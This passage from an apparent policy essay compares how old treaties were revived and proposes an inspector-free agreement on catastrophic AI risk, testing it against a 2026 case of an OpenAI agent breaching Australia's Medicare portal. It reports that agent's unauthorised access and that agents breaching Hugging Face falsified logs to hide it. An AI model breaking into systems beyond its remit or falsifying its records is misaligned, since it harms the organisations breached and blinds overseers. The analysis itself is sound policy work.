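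The Allies' decision to try individuals for starting a war was bold, because nobody had ever stood trial for that, although soldiers had been punishable for killing prisoners for generations. The Kellogg-Briand Pact established that Germany had broken a promise, but it gave much weaker support for punishing individuals, and the Allies had to create both the crime and the court in 1945. Kolb notes that the pact is still in force, though the UN Charter's wider ban on force has overshadowed it.

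#### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol had lost much of its authority by the 1960s. Egypt used poison gas in Yemen's civil war and drew little international response. The United States, which had signed in 1925 but not ratified, used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and argued that the protocol did not ban them. In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that the ban covered such agents. The United States ratified the protocol in 1975 but kept its interpretation.

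Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops revived the Geneva Protocol, to which both countries were parties. Iran asked the UN to investigate, and the team that the Secretary-General sent in 1984 confirmed that chemical weapons had been used. The Security Council condemned their use that March but did not name Iraq until 1986. Neither statement stopped the attacks. In March 1988 Iraqi forces killed several thousand people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja.

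In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the protocol and called for a quick agreement to ban the weapons entirely. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. The revival did little for Iraq's victims, but it gave the UN a way to investigate attacks and probably hastened a treaty with inspectors.

### What a revival needs

Four conditions seem to have helped these treaties return to use. The Genocide Convention and the Geneva Protocol met all four. The Kellogg-Briand Pact met only two, and it returned to use only because the Allies had won the Second World War.

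| Condition | Genocide Convention, 1993 | Kellogg-Briand Pact, 1945 | Geneva Protocol, 1984 | ENMOD today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A triggering event | War in Bosnia | The Second World War | Iraq's gas attacks | None accepted as such |
| A procedure that one state can start alone | Lawsuit under Article IX | None | Request to the Secretary-General | Request for experts, or a complaint to the Security Council |
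| An existing forum | International Court of Justice | None; the Allies created a tribunal | Secretary-General and Security Council | Security Council; the experts' committee exists only on paper |
| New evidence | Refugees, journalists and later criminal trials | Captured German documents | Patients and samples from the battlefield | Satellite and field data on damage, but little on cause or intent |

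ENMOD most clearly lacks a triggering event. The nearest candidate so far may be the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine in June 2023, which flooded several hundred square kilometres. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to ENMOD, and each blamed the other. It is doubtful that the treaty covers the act, because the attacker destroyed a structure, as with the oil wells, though the river then caused the damage. Neither government brought a formal complaint under ENMOD. Ukraine could already accuse Russia under other laws, including the law of war, and would have gained little by starting with an untested treaty.

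ENMOD's procedures make it easier to revive. Any party can ask the Secretary-General to convene the experts' committee, even if few other parties are interested. At the 1992 conference, some states also wanted to use the committee to clarify what the treaty covers. A small country worried about its neighbour's cloud seeding could therefore bring the treaty back into use by sending a letter. A review conference is only slightly harder to obtain, since it needs ten favourable replies and the EU members that are already parties could supply them all.

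The bodies that hear complaints are the weaker part of the complaint system. The committee cannot rule on a breach, and four of the Security Council's veto-holding members are parties to ENMOD and could use their vetoes to protect themselves. Vöneky calls the treaty "toothless" against these four, which are also among the most technologically advanced states. Because there is no court to turn to, a state complaining about one of them could probably obtain only a report and a public debate.

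Better monitoring can show that a region lost half its rain, but the complainant must also show that another state's operation caused the loss and had a hostile purpose. Climate change makes it harder to establish how much rain would have fallen without the operation. Newspaper reports exposed the American operation in Vietnam, and another case would probably also require a leak from inside the programme.

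ENMOD therefore has a procedure that could start a revival, but there has been no suitable event to prompt one, and no forum could settle the case. The easiest improvement would be to hold a conference before any crisis, because once a state is accused, it and its allies have a reason to read every definition narrowly.

### What revival costs

An old treaty keeps its old definitions. The Genocide Convention still leaves out political groups, and judges in 2026 were divided over how to prove the intent it defined in 1948. For half a century after the Geneva Protocol, states disputed whether it covered tear gas and herbicides. The meaning of "peaceful purposes" in ENMOD has never been tested. While a treaty's meaning is uncertain, a cautious army may avoid anything that could breach it. If the first case ended in favour of the accused, that could remove the caution and weaken the treaty.

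States also revive treaties selectively. The Soviet Union had joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact and invaded Finland in 1939, but Soviet judges sat at Nuremberg and no Soviet leader was on trial. In the 1980s the Security Council was slow to name Iraq as a user of chemical weapons, when several of its members preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one. Reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention keep some accused states out of the International Court of Justice, and the victims of those states may reasonably see this as unfair. Refusing to hear any case until the court can hear them all would not help these victims, and it would protect every other offender too.

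A government can also use a revived treaty to justify aggression. Russia alleged genocide when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a government could use an accusation of weather warfare in the same way. The risk is probably greater with ENMOD than with the Genocide Convention, because a government could cite any drought or flood as evidence and no court would have the power to clear the accused.

Judgment usually comes long after the harm. Bosnia waited almost 14 years for its final judgment, Croatia more than 15 and The Gambia seven. Some prosecutions took longer. In the 1980s, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq chemicals for making mustard gas. A court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes in December 2005, more than 17 years after the chemical attack on Halabja.

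## Could the design work for frontier AI?

States have not agreed on a treaty on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but they may already have some duty to prevent them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that existing international law obliges every state to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. If this is right, a new agreement would mainly have to spell out the duty and give other states a way to enforce it.

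### What states may already owe

The argument starts from the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should not wait for proof before acting against a serious danger. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when the damage could be serious or irreversible. Druzin and colleagues think AI fits this rule, because experts disagree about whether it could cause human extinction and proof might come too late. They add that states have extended the principle to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied the principle to due diligence and required states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks". A few months after their article appeared, the International Court of Justice used similar language in its climate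 opinion.

Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life, which human rights treaties protect and which Druzin and colleagues also consider customary law. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, considers that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life and can violate the right even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must regulate dangerous activities at every stage, from licensing to supervision. On this basis, a state where companies develop AI would have to license and supervise them. If a system attacked people, the state would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible. These obligations would come close to a duty to prevent and punish, without a new treaty.

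The argument is weakest where it extends the precautionary principle from the environment to AI. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a scholar who confines the principle to the environment, and a 2006 World Trade Organization panel that noted no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof, so a claimant could not simply demand that a developer prove its system safe.

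The human rights cases mostly concern dangers that people already understood, such as a rubbish tip, a reservoir and mudslides. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away, but found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes and culture, not their right to life. A claim about a future AI system would be harder still, since experts dispute whether the danger exists.

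Another critic, the American law professor John McGinnis, argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about whether it threatens human survival, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can calculate its probability. His view supports some regulation of AI but gives little guidance on how much.

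Enforcement is also difficult. China has signed the UN treaty on civil and political rights but never ratified it, and the United States does not let individuals take complaints to the treaty's committee. The European Court of Human Rights can hear claims against Britain and France, which have important AI laboratories, but not against the United States or China, which lead the field. Human rights law also places no direct obligations on companies. Existing law probably obliges a government to investigate a credible warning and to have some controls on AI developers, but it does not settle how strict those controls must be.

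Governments that regulate AI can also use precaution as a defence in trade disputes. World Trade Organization judges have accepted that a state protecting health may rely on a respected minority of scientists. A foreign AI company could not win a trade case merely by showing that most experts disagreed with the regulator.

### Where existing plans put verification

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty in which verification is central. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants states to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²²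 and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the ban would cover a new model trained with the same amount.

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. Under the plan, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. It would draw on intelligence agencies, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Each government would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The plan combines duties at home with outside checks, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

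Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil took a looser approach in 2023. Their treaty would ban systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power but leave the enforcement agency to later negotiations. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a "conditional" AI safety treaty. Developers using more than a threshold amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

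The International Criminal Court is a different model, with no inspectors. It takes cases only when states with jurisdiction are unwilling or unable to prosecute, and its prosecutor can start from information that anyone sends in. A similar court for AI could try executives whose own governments protected them. But it would usually act after the harm, and neither the United States nor China is a member of the existing court. The United States also objects to the court trying nationals of non-members for crimes on a member's territory. That objection would be stronger for AI, since a system running in California can do damage in almost any country.

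There is already a binding treaty on AI with little verification, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024). It requires AI to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its parties report to a conference and have no inspectors. Each party must also assess whether to ban certain uses of AI, but only where it "considers such uses incompatible" with those values. ENMOD's Article IV similarly leaves the judgement to each state. Druzin and colleagues point out that the AI convention does not specifically address threats to human survival.

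| Plan | Main rule | Who checks | What states do at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ calculations | A coalition led by the United States and China | Ban dangerous research and help locate chips |
| Compute cap treaty (2023) | No systems above an agreed cap | An agency that states would negotiate later | Prepare for emergencies and protect whistleblowers |
| Conditional treaty (2025) | Strict oversight above a threshold | A network of AI safety institutes | Enforce audits and pauses |
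| Council of Europe convention (2024) | AI must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No inspectors; parties report to a conference | Nearly everything |

### A draft without inspectors

The illustrative agreement below draws on the older treaties, with changes where they failed. It applies the prevent-and-punish duty to catastrophic AI risks and does not set up an inspectorate.

- **Article 1: forbidden act.** No party may develop or run an AI system that could cause mass deaths or disable essential services if the operator cannot reliably control it.
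- **Article 2: duty to prevent.** Each party must take all necessary measures to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from doing this. At a minimum, it must license the most capable systems and require independent audits. Developers must monitor their AI agents, keep records of what the agents do, and report serious incidents to a national authority within 72 hours of discovery. Any unauthorised entry by an agent into another organisation's computers counts as serious.
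- **Article 3: duty to punish.** Each party must make it a crime to commit the forbidden act knowingly or recklessly, or to conceal a serious incident. It must fine companies in proportion to their revenue, and must extradite suspects or submit their cases to prosecutors.
- **Article 4: notification.** A party that learns of an incident affecting another state must tell a named contact there within 48 hours, even if it knows only some of the facts. It must inform all the parties within 30 days.
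- **Article 5: standing.** Each party owes these duties to all the others, and any of them may complain of a breach without having suffered harm.
- **Article 6: court.** Any party may bring a dispute to the International Court of Justice, and no party may opt out. The agreement does not authorise force, and the court may rule on any force that a party uses in its name.
- **Article 7: meetings.** The parties meet every year and can update the technical definitions by a two-thirds vote.

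Article 1 would be the hardest to apply, because experts have not agreed on a test for whether an operator can reliably control a system. A court would hear respected scientists on both sides and might wait for a disaster to settle the question. Article 2 avoids much of this difficulty because a missing licensing law is itself a breach, as under Resolution 1540. Article 2 also requires "necessary" measures, following the wording of the Biological Weapons Convention rather than the weaker wording of ENMOD.

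The draft covers governments as well as companies, which some military and intelligence agencies would probably refuse to accept. States exempted their armed forces from much of the nuclear terrorism convention and would very likely want the same here. The agreement would then do nothing about a secret government project, but it would still cover the companies that train the best-known frontier systems.

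Individuals are harder to punish for harm from AI than for harm from germ weapons, because the harm is more often unintended. Growing anthrax for a weapon is deliberate, but an AI agent can break into a computer without anyone wanting it to. Druzin and colleagues argue that developers who go ahead despite a grave risk they cannot predict should bear more responsibility, not less. But prosecutors would find recklessness hard to prove when the whole industry takes similar risks. Concealing an incident would be easier to prove, since emails and logs can show what managers knew and when.

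Article 6 might keep out the countries that matter most. China and the United States both reject the court's automatic jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention, and neither seems likely to accept it over its leading technology companies. The drafters could allow reservations, as the Genocide Convention does. That would probably be better than losing both countries, because the reporting duties are useful even when no court can enforce them.

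The voting rule in Article 7 responds to the deadlock over biological weapons. AI also changes so quickly that a definition might be outdated within a year or two. States may refuse to let a majority change their obligations, so a party might need the right to opt out of a change.

### Laws that could carry the duties

Some recent laws already do part of what Articles 2 and 3 require.

| Duty | Existing law | Main gap |
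|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of their largest models | Notification is not a licence |
| Audits | The AI Act requires testing of the largest models; South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires risk assessments | Developers can do much of the testing themselves |
| Incident reports | California's SB 53 (2025) allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours from January 2027 | Minor intrusions may fall outside the definitions |
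| Fines for companies | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher, under the AI Act; up to $1 million per violation in California | California's maximum is tiny for a leading AI company |
| Punishment of individuals | Ordinary laws on computer crime | Most require intent or knowledge |

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, but its rules for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models a year later.

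The American laws in the table are state laws, but the United States as a whole would owe the duties under a treaty, so a good law in California would not excuse a gap in Texas. None of these laws clearly obliges a government to warn another country when a company's AI agent breaks into that country's computers. Article 4 would add that duty.

### The breach of Australia's health portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 provides a practical test of the draft. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally builds into its public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed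 patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Documents that the government gave parliament in November show how slowly the news travelled.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, which was reviewing old test and training runs |
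| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, meant for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness, told the national cyber intelligence agency and took the portal offline |
| 17 September | Advisers to the responsible minister |
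| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The public |

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach for almost 12 weeks. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

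Existing international law offered Australia little, because the breach threatened nobody's life and the damage was probably too small for the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. Article 1 of the draft would not have forbidden the breach, but Article 2 would have required OpenAI to monitor the agent and report the breach to the American authorities, and Article 4 would have required those authorities to tell Australia. California's incident law probably did not cover the breach, because its definition of an incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers outside testing.

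If OpenAI had reported within 72 hours of 12 August and the American government had passed on the news within another 48, as the draft requires, Australia would have known by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. A named contact would also have kept the email from sitting unread, and might have shortened the nine days before the news reached the prime minister's office.

Monitoring might have shortened the first eight weeks, but reporting deadlines could not have, because OpenAI itself seems not to have noticed the breach during that time. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing OpenAI had since begun to watch test runs in real time, which let it report another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. This claim comes from the company, but it suggests that a duty to monitor would achieve more than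 a tighter reporting deadline.

Under the draft, probably no one would have gone to prison. Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", and a prosecutor would have struggled to show that this was concealment. The company might have paid a fine for reporting late. The Australian government is still considering whether the breach violated its existing laws.

The documents also show why a state should tell all the parties about an incident, not just the victim. On 18 September an Australian official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The victim's government had its own reasons to control the news, and until both sides agreed to publish, other countries with similar portals would have learned nothing. OpenAI later said it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its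 agents.

A suspected breach of this kind is easier to investigate than a suspected germ weapons programme, because the developer usually holds a detailed record of what its system did. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of such data. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. But outsiders must trust the company to keep these records and search them honestly, and the records themselves may be wrong. OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

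### What the compliance model predicts

The Australian breach was an accident that no government wanted. A government that secretly breaks an AI agreement to get ahead of its rivals is a much harder case, and the model of the temptation to cheat suggests how much harder. In the earlier example, each year of cooperation is worth 10 to a state (b = 10) and other states have a 5 per cent chance of detecting a violation (p = 0.05). AI develops so fast that governments may value next year's benefits at only half of this year's (δ = 0.5). In that case, the agreement holds only if cheating gains a state no more than 0.5, a twentieth of the value of one year of cooperation. Any government that took the AI race seriously would expect to gain more than that from cheating.

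A decisive lead makes secret work harder to deter. If a year of such work could bring a government 20 in every later year, as in the earlier example, a 5 per cent chance of detection would not deter a government that put its chance of success above about one in twenty. Even a 50 per cent chance of detection would not deter one that put its chance of success above one in three.

Supporters of weak agreements could reply that 5 per cent is too pessimistic. Scher and colleagues stress that frontier training needs large numbers of expensive chips. Foreign agencies can watch chip sales, electricity supplies and construction sites without entering the country. If this raised the chance of detection to 50 per cent, the agreement would withstand gains of up to 5. But a data centre that serves ordinary customers may look from outside much like one training a forbidden system. Better methods also reduce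 the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so a secret project may get easier to hide each year. Detection that would deter a large training run today could therefore fail within a few years.

Fear of a shared disaster might restrain governments even if detection could not, but only if they know where the danger begins. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its developers are likely to lose control of it, so a government can always hope that a slightly more capable system will be safe. Cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments when players faced a similar uncertainty.

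Accidents and private offenders are different, because a state often suffers when its own companies are careless. Suppose, using invented figures, that licensing and audits cost a government 2 units a year and reduce the annual chance of a serious accident from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If an accident would cost the country 50 units, the controls prevent an average loss of 3 units a year. That is more than they cost, so the government would pay for them even if no other state could check that it had.

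If most of the victims live abroad, the government may see less reason to act. Suppose the accident would cost its own country only 20. The controls would then save it 1.2 a year and still cost 2, so it would gain 0.8 a year by neglecting them. A 5 per cent chance of detection can deter gains of only up to 0.5, but a 10 per cent chance would deter gains of up to 1. In this case even a modest improvement in detection, perhaps from compulsory incident reports and protected whistleblowers, could change what the government does.

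The two cases can overlap, however, because the same company may be building both the system that gives its country a lead and the system that causes the accident, and audits slow down both. If officials feared that the delay would help a rival, they might put the cost of the controls at 5 instead of 2. Even a country that bore the full damage of 50 would then gain 2 by neglecting the controls. A race can therefore remove a shared interest in safety even if no government wants an accident.

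Whether the design could work for frontier AI seems to depend mainly on how much each duty would hold developers back. Reporting a breach, naming a contact or protecting a whistleblower barely slows a developer, so states might do these things even while they compete. Licences and audits are a greater burden, and a government might quietly weaken them if it thought it was falling behind. A ban on training powerful systems would take away what the competitors want most. A treaty without inspectors could plausibly support the reporting duties and perhaps the audits, but a ban of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would need much stronger verification.

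### The accord and the US–China dialogue

Governments have so far taken only some of the easier steps. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The vice-president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

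The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. One of the controls is meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. By the same date, each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

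These promises cover part of the draft's duty to prevent, though each company hires its own auditor. The accord is not a treaty, so neither Australia nor any other country has a right to complain if a company breaks it. Because it is voluntary, the companies can also stop complying if a competitor pulls ahead.

Australia may go further. Its government is considering compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI supports compulsory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). An Australian law would apply to companies that do business there, but it could not oblige the American government to share what it knew.

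The United States and China have begun to address that problem between themselves. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the channel at a summit in September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

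The channel resembles the notification article in the draft, but it needs domestic laws to support it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. He thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, a breach like the one in Australia would go unreported.

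After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This promise would be very hard to verify, because an outsider could seldom tell whether an officer had really considered an attack or had simply approved a machine's choice. The two countries may keep it anyway, because neither wants to lose control of its own forces. If AI came to make military decisions much faster than people could, both countries would be more tempted to leave the officer out.

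Both governments still treat AI as a contest. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describe the new chip restrictions as one of several tests of the improved relations.

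In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected international regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to the Brazilian outlet Veja's report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. An agreement with a court clause therefore has almost no chance under the present US administration. A narrower agreement requiring states to make companies report incidents and to warn each other would fit what both leaders have already accepted. They are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
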